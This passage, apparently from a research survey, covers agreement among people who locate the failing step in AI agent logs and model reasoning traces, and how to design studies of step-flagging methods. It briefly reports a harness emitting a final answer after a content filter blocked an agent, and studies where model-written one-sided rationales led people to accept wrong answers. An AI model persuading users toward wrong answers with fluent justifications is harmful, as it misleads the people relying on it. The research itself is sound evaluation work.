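In Who&When, a single expert first labeled each run and noted any uncertainty about the label. The experts marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain and discussed these until they all agreed. Each expert then checked a colleague's labels. If the first expert was confident, nobody else had to find the failing step without seeing that expert's answer, so Who&When can't show how often experts agree when they work alone. Its final labels also don't show whether the experts agreed at once or argued at length.

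### What a consensus label hides

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. Of those 14, nine contained several separate attempts at the task, five involved poor coordination between agents, and seven had no clear error that the reviewers could find at the labeled step, with some runs counted more than once.

In one run, the agents tried four times to find a web page, each time with a new plan. On the second attempt, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked an unrelated control and didn't report the problem. Both agents were at fault, and the other attempts may also have contained errors, but the label can include only one agent and one step.

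Better annotators would still face this ambiguity. Ma and colleagues edited failed runs and restarted them, and found that several changes could each make the same run succeed. Such a run has several decisive errors under the Who&When definition, and labelling the earliest is only a convention.

A method can therefore be marked wrong for naming a step as defensible as the labeled one. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels that the reviewers considered certain and 7% of those they considered uncertain. This gap may be exaggerated, because the reviewers noticed the problem by comparing models' answers with the labels and so may have looked most closely at the labels that the models had missed.

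Defining the failing step differently can also change which step is chosen. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 88 of the runs and record the earliest fault that led to the failure. In 37 of them, it chose a step before the labeled one. Because a language model made these choices, they don't measure disagreement among people. The researchers also searched the raw logs and found that in 26 of the 58 runs from one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had written. The Who&When labels cannot represent this kind of failure.

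### Experts who did not have to agree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the disagreement between experts in its dataset, MP-Bench, which contains 289 failed runs. The researchers recruited three experts through a freelancing site, interviewed them and checked their work on sample logs. Each expert then reviewed every run alone, marked any step they thought contributed to the failure, gave a reason and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total, with each expert spending 31 minutes on a typical long run and 14 minutes on a short one.

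The experts agreed on relatively few of the steps they marked:

| Experts who marked the step | Share of all steps that anyone marked |
|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

These shares also show how often a second expert would confirm a mark. The experts made about 160 marks for every 100 steps in the table. For a mark picked at random, the chance that another randomly chosen expert also marked that step is about 48%. A tool that flagged exactly the steps one expert marked would therefore have less than half of its flags confirmed by another expert.

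The figures leave out steps that none of the three experts marked, which are also cases of agreement. They also count some small differences as disagreements. For example, if an agent repeats a mistake, one expert may mark both places and another only the first.

In and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different ideas of how the task should have been done. One expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another is happy for them to start by writing code. The researchers deliberately gave the experts no guidance on such questions. But the experts may also have understood "failure-inducing" differently or missed things in a long log.

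Random oversights alone would produce a different pattern. If every step in the table had been equally easy to notice, and the experts had made the same number of marks, all three would have marked about 10% of the steps, exactly two would have marked 39%, and only one would have marked 50%. The actual shares marked by all three and by only one are both higher. Some failures were evidently clear to all three experts, while many others convinced only one.

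Because of this, In and colleagues rank the steps by the share of experts who marked them and do not name a single cause. In the invented run below, a group of agents has to find the price of a Saturday train ticket:

| Step | What happens | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner sends the browsing agent to a travel blog | Marked | | | 1/3 |
| 2 | The browsing agent reports the weekday fare as the Saturday fare | Marked | Marked | Marked | 3/3 |
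| 3 | The planner asks a checking agent to confirm the fare | | | | 0 |
| 4 | The checking agent approves the fare without opening the page | | Marked | Marked | 2/3 |
| 5 | The planner gives the weekday fare as the answer | | | | 0 |

The ranking is step 2, step 4, then step 1. Steps 3 and 5 are not ranked because nobody marked them. A developer would fix the misread fare first, then make the checker open the page, and might reasonably leave the choice of website alone.

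To score an automatic method, In and colleagues compare its ranking with the experts'. In the simplest version of their measure, each step that the method lists earns its share divided by log₂(position + 1), and the total is divided by the total for a perfect ranking. The perfect total for the train example is

1 + (2/3)/log₂3 + (1/3)/log₂4 = 1.59

A method that flags only step 2 scores 1/1.59 = 0.63, one that flags only step 4 scores 0.42, and one that flags only step 1 scores 0.21. With a single label on step 2, the scores would be 1, 0 and 0.

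Language models scored well above chance on this kind of measure, which led In and colleagues to conclude that earlier benchmarks had understated the models' ability. That is plausible for runs with several good answers, but a score that gives partial credit isn't comparable with one that requires an exact match.

### The case for a single answer

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Their benchmark has 220 failed runs, and their three annotators discussed uncertain cases until they agreed on one agent and one step. They argue that the purpose of a label is to help a developer repair the system, and that much of the apparent ambiguity comes from incomplete logs.

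Who&When records each agent's output but not all of its input. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its runs, developers could not reliably find the cause of the failure from such logs. In Chen and colleagues' own runs, a model found the labeled step 30% of the time when given the full logs, including each agent's instructions and inputs, and 17% of the time when given only the outputs. Missing inputs may also explain some of the disagreement in MP-Bench, since In and colleagues describe its logs as sequences of agent actions.

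Chen and colleagues also use a stricter rule, under which the decisive step is the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. A mistake is not yet decisive if a later agent has the job of catching it. In the train example, the decisive step is therefore step 4, where the checker approves a fare it has not checked. All three experts marked step 2, but their agreement doesn't make it decisive, because the mistake could still have been corrected.

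Even with full logs and this rule, the annotators did not always agree before discussion. Chen and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A common rule of thumb is to require at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. According to the paper, the researchers divided the runs evenly among the annotators, although alpha requires at least two labels per run. The paper doesn't give the number of runs that had more than one label.

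An alpha of 0.64 is not directly comparable with the percentages from MP-Bench, because alpha depends on how common each answer is. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, reported a low alpha even though raters gave the same answer fairly often. The experts brought in to settle disagreements also disagreed with one another.

A single label makes sense if the rule picks out one step and the log contains enough information to apply it. Discussion can then correct oversights that a ranking would record as differences of opinion. But the annotators had to keep discussing until they agreed, so their unanimous final labels are not evidence that each run has only one cause. A ranking represents disagreement more accurately, but it measures how many experts blamed a step rather than how much the step mattered, and the survey of AI narratives showed how far the two can differ.

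*AgentRx* (2026) describes a compromise in which annotators first mark every failure in a run and then choose the earliest one from which the agent does not recover. Researchers get a single label for scoring, and anyone who disagrees with it can see the other failures that were marked.

### Agreement depends on how clear the error is

People can agree almost perfectly when an error is easy to define. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked people without special expertise to find the first mistake in traces from Google's PaLM 2 model. Each of the four tasks had 300 traces. At least three people read each trace, judging one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake.

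| Task | Average number of steps | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words alphabetically | 11.7 | 0.979 |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 5.4 | 0.998 |
| Working out an order from clues | 8.3 | 0.996 |
| Arithmetic with several operations | 5.0 | 0.984 |

In one trace, the model had to sort four words and left out "hypochlorite" when it combined its partial lists. Anyone who compares the lists can see the omission. Tyen and colleagues chose their tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous, so these figures show what is possible under favourable conditions.

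Other studies have reached high agreement by choosing the annotators or the traces carefully. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) accepted 21 of 91 candidate annotators and removed the ratings of anyone who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. The remaining annotators named the same first incorrect step in 92% of cases. Agreement was lower on another set of solutions, and the researchers attribute this to subtler errors in solutions that still reach the right answer.

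*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports similar effects in logs from AI agents. Annotators could mark a step only if it contained an explicit mistake and the log contained evidence of that mistake. Agreement was very high on one set of tasks (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91, on a scale similar to alpha). On harder programming tasks, no two of the three annotators chose the same step in 24 of the 110 runs. The researchers dropped those runs, and kappa for the other 86 was 0.67. Kappa would presumably have been lower with the dropped runs included.

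The ProcessBench figures also come from a filtered set. The 48% unanimity rate for faulty solutions to the hardest problems covers only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. If they discarded faulty solutions to these problems at the overall rate of about 30%, the rate before filtering was about a third. It was probably lower, since hard problems produced more disagreement. Agreement was much higher on solutions judged correct, where the first three annotators were unanimous in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the problem set.

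### From agent logs to a single model's reasoning

Some causes of disagreement are specific to groups of agents. A single model writes each reasoning trace, so nobody has to divide the blame between an agent that gave bad instructions and another that followed them badly. Missing inputs are also less of a problem, because readers can see the question the model was given and everything it wrote while answering. Most traces also don't depend on websites that have since changed.

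A single model can also abandon one approach and make a different mistake in the next, as in the pet insurance trace, or repeat a bad argument several times, as in the coffee shop trace. Readers must then choose between the step where a mistake first appears and the step where the model finally relies on it. As with the agents, correcting either step might fix the answer.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* provides the most direct evidence. Six annotators read 18 physics traces, each from a single model, and reached 43% agreement on the exact first error. Pairs of annotators were within one step of each other 64% of the time, so some of the disagreement was about neighbouring steps. Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement in their discussions. The researchers eventually decided that trying an unsuitable method and dropping it was not an error, but making a false claim along the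 way was.

These annotators looked for the first false step. The researchers chose this over the step most responsible for the answer because identifying the latter requires a second, less reliable judgement about what the error caused later. People asked for the "critical" step might therefore agree even less. However, the sample was small, with eighteen traces from six questions.

### How disagreement limits agreement with a flag

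If readers disagree about a trace, no flag can match all of them. Suppose that a share *p*ᵢ of readers would name step *i* after searching the whole trace. Two readers chosen at random then agree with probability Σ*p*ᵢ², and the best possible flag, on the most popular step, agrees with a share max(*p*ᵢ) of them. These quantities are related by

Σ*p*ᵢ² ≤ max(*p*ᵢ) ≤ √(Σ*p*ᵢ²)

Σ*p*ᵢ² averaged about 0.43 for the physics traces, so the best set of flags would have matched between 43% and 66% of such annotators. A method that scored 55% on these traces might already be close to the best possible score, but 55% on the word-sorting traces would be poor.

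A method can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it is no better than they are at finding the failing step. If 60% of readers choose one step, 30% choose a second and 10% choose a third, two readers picked at random agree 46% of the time. A method that always flags the most popular step agrees with 60% of readers.

The GPO survey has no such benchmark, because Yu and colleagues did not ask anyone to search the traces freely. Its lowest agreement rate, 44% on the date puzzle, may be only weak evidence against the flag, since the students were split mainly between two neighbouring steps. Asking readers to search freely would show whether they were equally divided over the whole trace.

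### How a short list creates agreement

A random draw can leave rival steps off the list, as it did on three of the GPO items, and this can raise agreement well above its level in a free search. Suppose 30% of readers would choose the flagged step in a 20-step trace, and the other 70% would scatter their choices across the remaining 19. A survey shows the flagged step with three others drawn at random. On average, 3/19 × 70%, or about 11%, of readers would have chosen one of those three in a free search.

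Everyone whose favourite step is missing now has to choose something else. If they divide among the four options in the same proportions as the other readers, agreement with the flag is roughly

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.11) = 73%

Correcting for guessing lowers this only to 64%, more than twice the 30% who would have chosen the step freely. In a 100-step trace, the same 30% would become about 93% before that correction. The result depends on what readers choose when their preferred step isn't listed. If they choose the nearest listed step, the flagged step gains most when the unlisted steps they prefer are close to it, and may lose votes when those steps are close to a distractor.

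People may also be more likely to accept a proposed location than to find it themselves. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models look for the earliest token at which an answer went wrong. Human annotators reviewed the tokens that at least two models agreed on and approved more than 86% of them. Requiring agreement had already filtered out many difficult cases, so the approval rate doesn't show that people would have found the same tokens on their own.

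Agreement on a short list can be genuine. Some readers miss an error in a long trace but recognise it immediately when a survey lists it, so their votes are better informed than their free choices would have been. A high agreement rate could come from this recognition or from the lack of other plausible steps on the list, and the votes alone don't show which.

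## Whether readers can find a known error, and what sways them

People may agree with a flag without being able to find the error themselves. Researchers can test this by planting an error in a known step and asking people to find it. In two such studies, students reading ordinary text found the right step only about two-thirds of the time, even though the traces were short. What people see alongside a flag can also sway them. For example, a written explanation can make people more willing to accept an AI's judgement, sometimes even a wrong one.

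### Planted errors in six formats

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. GPT-5 wrote the traces, and the researchers kept 27 problems that it solved correctly in every format. The problems came from GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. Traces for the 27 problems averaged just under four steps. For nine of these problems, the researchers planted one error per trace, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. They checked the 42 flawed traces by hand.

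The 50 participants came from university classes. In this part of the study, each saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. They could name the faulty step, answer "No error" or answer "I cannot determine". In the table, any answer to a sound trace except "No error" counts as doubting it.

| Format | Found the planted error | Doubted a sound trace |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 of 26 (58%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
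| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 21 of 24 (88%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 30 of 46 (65%) | 13 of 104 (13%) |
| Plan, then solution | 12 of 24 (50%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Series of smaller problems | 19 of 26 (73%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Solution based on a stored template | 12 of 27 (44%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| All formats | 109 of 173 (63%) | 32 of 227 (14%) |

Participants noticed errors much more often than they located them. They answered "No error" for 10 of the 173 flawed traces. They named a step in 153 cases and were right in 109 of them (71%). If every trace had four steps, the correction for guessing lowers this to about 62%. Lim and colleagues report higher figures for locating errors, up to 95.5% for plain step-by-step reasoning, because they exclude people who saw no error or couldn't decide.

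Plain reasoning did best, although slightly more participants preferred the format that starts with a plan. The gap between 88% and 50% is probably too large to be explained by which students happened to answer. But each figure rests on only six flawed traces, so one inconspicuous error could lower a format's score a lot. The differences in false alarms are less certain, since a gap like the one between 2 of 26 and 5 of 24 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

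Errors in real traces are probably harder to find, because real traces are usually much longer and a reader sees only one for each problem. In this study, a participant who had already read a sound solution to the same problem could compare it with the flawed one.

### Undergraduates checking grade-school mathematics

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions each to GSM8K problems. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different kind, such as a wrong unit conversion or a number that did not match the problem. The solutions had four to seven steps. Each student used one of four layouts:

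| Layout | Named the right faulty step |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 66.1% |
| Text with coloured numbers, one step at a time | 79.3% |
| Lines of simple computer code | 80.1% |
| Graph linking each quantity to the next | 85.2% |

All the students had taken a mathematics course beyond high school, so the arithmetic probably wasn't the main obstacle. They also did better when the same content was easier to follow. Zhou and colleagues describe checking a solution as a different skill from solving the problem, so a mathematics qualification alone doesn't show that someone is good at checking.

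The study's other measure, whether students correctly judged a solution right or wrong, is less useful because someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Students' actual scores ranged from 73.5% for plain text to 85.6% for the graph. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance and say a balanced set would have needed 18 questions, which they thought too tiring. The paper also contains a reporting error. It gives an identical test result for overall differences in judging solutions, locating errors and response time, which can hardly be right for all three. Its separate comparisons between pairs of layouts still favour all three interactive layouts over plain text for locating errors.

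Participants' opinions of a tool can't replace a measure of how often they find the error. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasonDiag, an interface that marks suspect steps in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. Sixteen people used it on two faulty traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The researchers did not report how often they found the right step, and nobody read the traces as plain text for comparison.

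ReasonDiag's red marks were often wrong. On 13 traces that annotators had labeled sentence by sentence, it found 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of its flags were correct. The researchers accepted many false flags to miss fewer errors, which is sensible if users check each flag. One mathematics student did this successfully in a 97-step trace, following the red lines back from the answer to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. But a high rating from users doesn't show how often they would reject a false flag.

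### Checking each participant's competence

A survey's agreement rate depends on its readers as well as its flags. Suppose a method always flags the true error, two-thirds of readers can find that error, and the rest guess among four options. The expected agreement is

2/3 + (1/3 × 1/4) = 75%

Readers who made no mistakes would produce the same 75% if the method flagged the true error in only three-quarters of the traces. Items with a known error can distinguish these cases because they test the readers separately from the method.

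A few known-error items are enough to detect guessing. If participants must get at least three of four right, with four options each, a guesser passes about 5% of the time. Someone who finds 85% of errors passes 89% of the time, and someone who finds 66%, the plain-text average in the study by Zhou and colleagues, passes 58% of the time. Four items therefore can't rank readers reliably, but nine per person, as in that study, give a better estimate.

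The planted errors should also resemble the errors the survey is about, and each should belong clearly to one step. A missing step, one of the nine kinds of error in the undergraduate study, has no obvious location in the text.

Yu and colleagues included no competence items in the GPO survey, but the counting problem, which has one obvious error, comes close. Most students found that error, though this is weak evidence that they could find subtler ones. Without individual answers, nobody can check whether the few who missed it also disagreed with GPO elsewhere. Attention checks like those in the AI narrative test catch people who don't read the instructions, but they would not have identified students who read carefully and still couldn't follow an argument.

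### Showing the correct answer

The students in the GPO survey saw the correct answer to each problem. This makes errors easier to find, but it also leads readers to look for a step that explains the wrong answer instead of checking whether each step is sound.

In the coat trace, a reader who knows the right price can quickly track the mistake to step 3, where the model adds the two discounts, and may never notice the harmless first error in step 2. Showing readers the correct answer therefore works better for questions about the root cause than for questions about the first error. It also prevents researchers from measuring false alarms, since readers know the trace contains an error. Participants in the six-format study doubted 14% of sound traces, which suggests that some readers will find fault with sound steps even when they haven't been told the answer is wrong.

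Knowing the correct answer is less helpful for deciding that a trace is sound, since a trace with a faulty step can still reach that answer. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, a human inspector consulted the correct answer while rereading traces in which a GPT model had found no mistake.

Showing readers a full solution may help them less than expected. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether language models could find the first error in a student's solution. The models struggled even when they could see a reference solution. They did markedly better with a corrected version of the student's own work, which was easier to compare step by step because it kept the student's approach. The same may be true of people, especially when a trace solves the problem in an unusual way.

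### Finding an error and judging its importance

Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step mattered most for the final answer, using a different problem with sound reasoning traces. This is close to the question in the GPO survey. Agreement was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.11 and 0.37 depending on the format, even though the traces had only about four steps. The wording may partly explain this. Participants were asked for the step that led most directly to the answer or was most important for producing it. The most direct step suggests the last calculation, but the most important one could be an early insight.

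The answers about flawed traces also suggest that people are poor at judging whether an error matters. When participants named a faulty step, they said it affected the final answer in 148 of 153 cases. At least 39 of those 148 steps did not contain the planted error. Some may have carried the mistake forward, but participants seem to have assumed that almost any fault they saw affected the answer. They also had trouble identifying the type of error, as only 43 of the 109 who named the right step chose the right type from a list.

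Someone who passes a test with planted errors is therefore qualified to judge whether a flag marks the first error, but not necessarily whether it marks the critical step. To test whether people can judge a step's importance, researchers would need items where they had measured each step's effect, for example by re-running the model, much as the AI narrative test did for single sentences.

### How explanations change acceptance

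Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had to judge an AI's answers without being able to check them easily. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus of $0.25 for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

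| Shown with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, though the rise for wrong answers is small. With traces, overall acceptance rose from 57.3% to 64.5%, but only because people accepted more right answers; they accepted wrong answers as often as they did without a trace. The traces therefore didn't help participants catch mistakes, but these figures don't show that participants got worse at catching them.

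The paper's results include no significance tests. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the difference between two percentages has a standard error of roughly 7 points, or more if some people accept answers more readily than others. The increase of nearly 15 points for right answers with a trace is probably real. The drop in accepted wrong answers when people saw arguments on both sides is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that such arguments help.

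Whether people found a trace helpful was a poor guide to its value. When they said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers but judged only 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They most often called the one-sided arguments helpful, although a different model had written these afterwards and had been told to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong.

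A rationale for a flagged step could have the same effect. A model that picks the wrong step can still write a fluent reason for its choice, and readers who approve the flag may be responding to that reason. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a wrong AI judgement with its evidence and reasoning had roughly half the odds of choosing the right label that unaided raters had, a significant difference. Raters who saw only the wrong judgement also scored somewhat lower than unaided raters, but not significantly.

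*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared written reasons with highlighting, in a study of tutors and online workers who received suggestions from an AI. Written reasons made participants significantly more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting part of the text did not. When shown both, tutors were wrong in 72% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and online workers in 84%. Highlighting might have a stronger effect in a survey about flagged steps, because the highlighted step is itself the suggestion. In this study, participants who saw no highlighting could apparently still see the AI's suggestion.

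But people don't accept every explanation equally. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, a study of fact-checking, correct rationales and expressions of certainty increased people's trust and their use of the AI's advice, while expressions of uncertainty reduced both. A rationale may therefore help readers recognise a good flag, as the program's check may have done for some of ARBOR's raters. To tell whether a rationale helps readers or just persuades them, researchers can ask for answers before and after showing it, as in the knee X-ray study. They can also attach equally confident rationales to some steps they know to be sound and measure how often people accept those rationales.

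## How to design a stronger forced-choice study

A stronger study can borrow from several earlier ones. The table compares four that asked people to judge steps.

| | Yu and colleagues | Levy and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which step is "more critical to the LLM's failure"? | Which step's removal would change a later step? | Is this step an example of the named failure? | Which step is wrong, if any? |
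| Items | Five failed traces, chosen by an unstated rule | 50 questions from correct traces | 422 cards from puzzle traces | Traces for nine problems, some with a planted error |
| Options | Flagged step and three random steps | One influential step and three without influence | Yes, no or undecided | Any step, "No error" or "I cannot determine" |
| Raters | 50 college students | 80 online participants with degrees | Four language-technology researchers, one per card | 50 university students |
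| Comparison | None | Measured effects of deletion | Six simpler methods | Six layouts of the reasoning |
| Measure | Share who chose the flag | Share of correct answers | Share of flags confirmed | Share who found the planted error |

Yu and colleagues used real failures but did not define "critical" or test a rival method. The other three studies filled one or more of these gaps. A single new study could fill them all at moderate cost.

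### One meaning of "critical"

The question should state a single meaning of "critical", the one the method uses. The table below gives a possible wording for each kind of method. The last column applies each wording to the coat trace from the first section, in which the model adds two discounts that it should apply one after the other.

| What the method flags | Question for participants | Step in the coat trace |
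|---|---|---|
| First error | Which step contains the earliest mistake, even if the mistake does no harm? | 2 |
| Root cause | Which step contains the mistake that the wrong answer rests on? | 3 |
| Largest fall in success | After which step did the model's chance of success fall most? | 1 |
| Largest rise in success | After which step did the model's chance of success rise most? | 4 |
| Effect of deletion | Without which step would the rest of the trace change most? | 1 |

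The last three questions sound odd because they ask readers to predict how the model would behave in other runs. If researchers doubt that anyone can answer such a question from the text, they should test the flag by re-running the model instead of asking readers. A more natural question wouldn't help, because the answers would be about a different claim. For GPO, the matching question is the one about the largest rise.

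Participants also need to remember the definition. Levy and colleagues kept theirs on the screen throughout the test. Researchers can use a practice item to check that participants understand the definition. The coat trace would work well, since someone who answers step 2 when asked for the root cause has misunderstood it.

The rest of the design assumes a method that flags root causes.

### Choosing the traces

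Researchers should fix the rule for choosing items before they see any flags, and register it publicly. One workable rule is to list every problem the model got wrong, sort them into three levels of difficulty, and draw the same number at random from each level.

Equal numbers make the levels easy to compare, but the overall agreement rate then needs weighting. Suppose readers agree with 80% of the flags on easy problems, 65% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones. The plain average is about 62%. If 20% of the model's failures are on easy problems, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones, the rate for its failures as a whole is

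0.2 × 80% + 0.3 × 65% + 0.5 × 40% = 55.5%

Each problem should appear only once. The 50 questions in the AI narrative test came from 30 traces for 15 problems, so they were less varied than questions from 50 separate problems would have been. The selection rule also has to specify exclusions, such as problems with a disputed answer (possibly the coffee shop story) and traces too long for anyone to read. Researchers should report how many traces they excluded, because if they leave out long traces, their conclusion applies only to short ones.

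The failures should be the model's own. Planted errors are useful for checking whether participants are competent, but a method can do well on them and badly on natural mistakes. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks on which AI models try to find the failing step in an agent's log. On one of them, GPT-4.1 tied with a simple word-based classifier that read each turn alone, without any context. Both found 82 of 163 failures. The tie concealed opposite strengths:

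| | Planted errors (108) | Natural failures (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

GPT-4.1 would have won clearly if a larger share of the failures had been natural. Subject matter may explain some of the difference, since every coding failure in the set had a planted error.

### Choosing the options

Participants should first read the whole trace and select any step in it, or answer that no step fits. They should then see the list of suggestions and answer again. The first answer shows what they thought before seeing any suggestions, and comparing it with the second shows how far the list changed their view. Some people will stick to their first answer just to be consistent, so a random half of the participants should see the list straight away.

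Every step on the list needs a reason to be there. Take the pet insurance trace, where GPO flagged step 8. Suppose that a general-purpose model picks step 3 and that a method based on the largest fall in success picks step 10. The list could then be:

| Option | Step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged step | 8, which gives a saving of −$520 | Tests the method |
| First rival's pick | 3, which plans the faulty comparison | Tests whether readers prefer an earlier cause |
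| Second rival's pick | 10, which gives the final answer of $520 | Tests whether readers prefer a later cause |
| Neighbouring step | 9, which rejects the negative saving | Tests whether readers agree on the exact place |
| Matched random step | 5, which works out the premiums | Shows how many votes a similar-looking step gets |
| None of these | | Lets readers reject the whole list |

If two methods pick the same step, it appears once in the list and its votes count for both methods. The shorter list does no harm. A mistake may be split between the flagged step and its neighbour, as in the date puzzle, so researchers should report both the share of readers who chose the flagged step and the share who chose either of the two.

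The matched random step has a precedent in research on topic models, programs that sort the words in a large collection of documents into themes. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether such themes make sense to people. Participants saw a theme's five most probable words along with one intruder, and picked the word that did not belong. "Apple" is easy to spot among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow, but if the five words have nothing in common, people can only guess.

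The intruder word needed a low probability in the theme shown, because otherwise it might belong there. It also needed a high probability in some other theme, because otherwise people might reject it just for being rare. When the intruder was a whole theme, Chang and colleagues used only the first condition. Participants saw part of a document and four themes, and the intruder was any theme with a low probability for that document. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) later added the second condition to this version of the task.

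The same two conditions apply to a reasoning trace. The flagging method should give the random step a low score in this trace, but the step should resemble those the method flags elsewhere. A simple way to achieve this resemblance is to match the random step to the flagged one in length and position in the trace. A step such as "Let me break this down" fails the second condition because few readers would blame it for anything.

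In the intruder task, Chang and colleagues tested three topic models, one of which was designed to find related themes. That model predicted new text best in most comparisons, but people found its intruders least often. The researchers suggest that some intruders came from a closely related theme and so seemed to belong. A random step that repeats the flagged mistake causes the same problem, because readers who choose it have still understood the trace. Someone who doesn't know which step the method flagged should therefore check the random steps for repeats before the study starts.

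Five steps is more than the three options that Tarrant and colleagues usually recommend for test questions, and they cite a meta-analysis of 80 years of research that reached the same conclusion. They argue that teachers struggle to invent more than two believable wrong answers and fill the remaining places with weak ones. This is less of a problem in a survey about flags, because rival methods supply believable alternatives. If the list has to be shorter, researchers can drop the random step first. When Tarrant and colleagues simulated removing the least popular option from each question and reassigned its votes at random, average scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

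A pilot with separate participants can show which random steps nobody picks. Researchers must set the rule for replacing those steps beforehand, and it should never replace steps picked by rival methods. If researchers remove popular distractors after seeing the votes, they can raise agreement as high as they like.

"None of these" is more controversial. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* reports that most assessment researchers advise against it, although one large study of college tests found that questions with it were only slightly harder and about as good at separating stronger from weaker students. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* objects that when a question calls for judgement and no option is absolutely true or false, "none of the above" makes people compare each option with every possible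 answer that isn't listed. This objection applies directly to questions about flagged steps.

A researcher testing a flag, unlike a teacher setting an exam, doesn't know that the best answer is on the list, so participants need a way to reject every option on it. Letting participants select a step freely first also answers much of the objection, because they have already considered the unlisted steps before they see the list.

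### Testing the options for giveaways

Readers can sometimes pick out the flagged step without following the reasoning. In the date puzzle, the flagged step was the longest of the four options, at nearly 60 words, while step 5 had about a dozen. It also contained "Wait" and "Hmm". A student who skimmed the list for hesitant wording could easily have chosen it.

Xu and Gao show how strong such cues can be. One of their benchmarks has 311 logs from an agent that plays text games, each with one planted error among 30 steps. They trained a classifier to score each step from its words alone, without seeing the task or any other step. The highest-scoring step was the error in all 311 logs. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found the error in 58.8%. Even simply picking the last step that contains any reasoning found the error in 310 logs, because the process that planted the errors had left the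 later steps without reasoning.

Researchers can run the same test on their own options, as follows:

1. Build option lists for a large number of failed traces. This is cheap because nobody has to read them, and 1,000 lists would put the standard error at about 1.3 points.
2. Describe each listed step by its surface features, such as its length, its place in the trace, its place on the list, and whether it contains a number, a word of doubt or a final answer.
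3. Train a simple classifier to guess the flagged step from these features. Keep all the traces for a problem together, so that the classifier never trains on a problem that it will later face in the test.
4. Compare its success with the chance rate, which is 20% for five steps.

The lists are well matched if the classifier finds the flagged step 22% of the time, but the random steps need closer matching if it finds that step 60% of the time. *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education* provides a measure for length alone, a z-score for how far the correct option's length departs from the norm. Across 691 dentistry questions, this score had almost no relation to how well a question separated stronger from weaker students. Checking length is still worthwhile here because the lengths of reasoning steps are harder to control than those of options a teacher writes.

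In the GPO survey, the flagged step was never the last of the four options. This would happen in about a quarter of surveys of this size even if every position were equally likely, but a larger study can avoid it by balancing the positions, as Levy and colleagues did.

A classifier can succeed even if the lists have no flaw. Xu and Gao point out that a planted error may be so obvious that a careful reader could spot it from that step alone. In a study of arithmetic mistakes, for example, "6 × 7 = 48" is a good reason to choose a step. The features in the second point therefore leave out the step's content.

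A stronger study would also give some participants the list without the problem or the trace. If this group chooses the flagged step as often as the other participants do, the others' votes are no evidence that they followed the reasoning.

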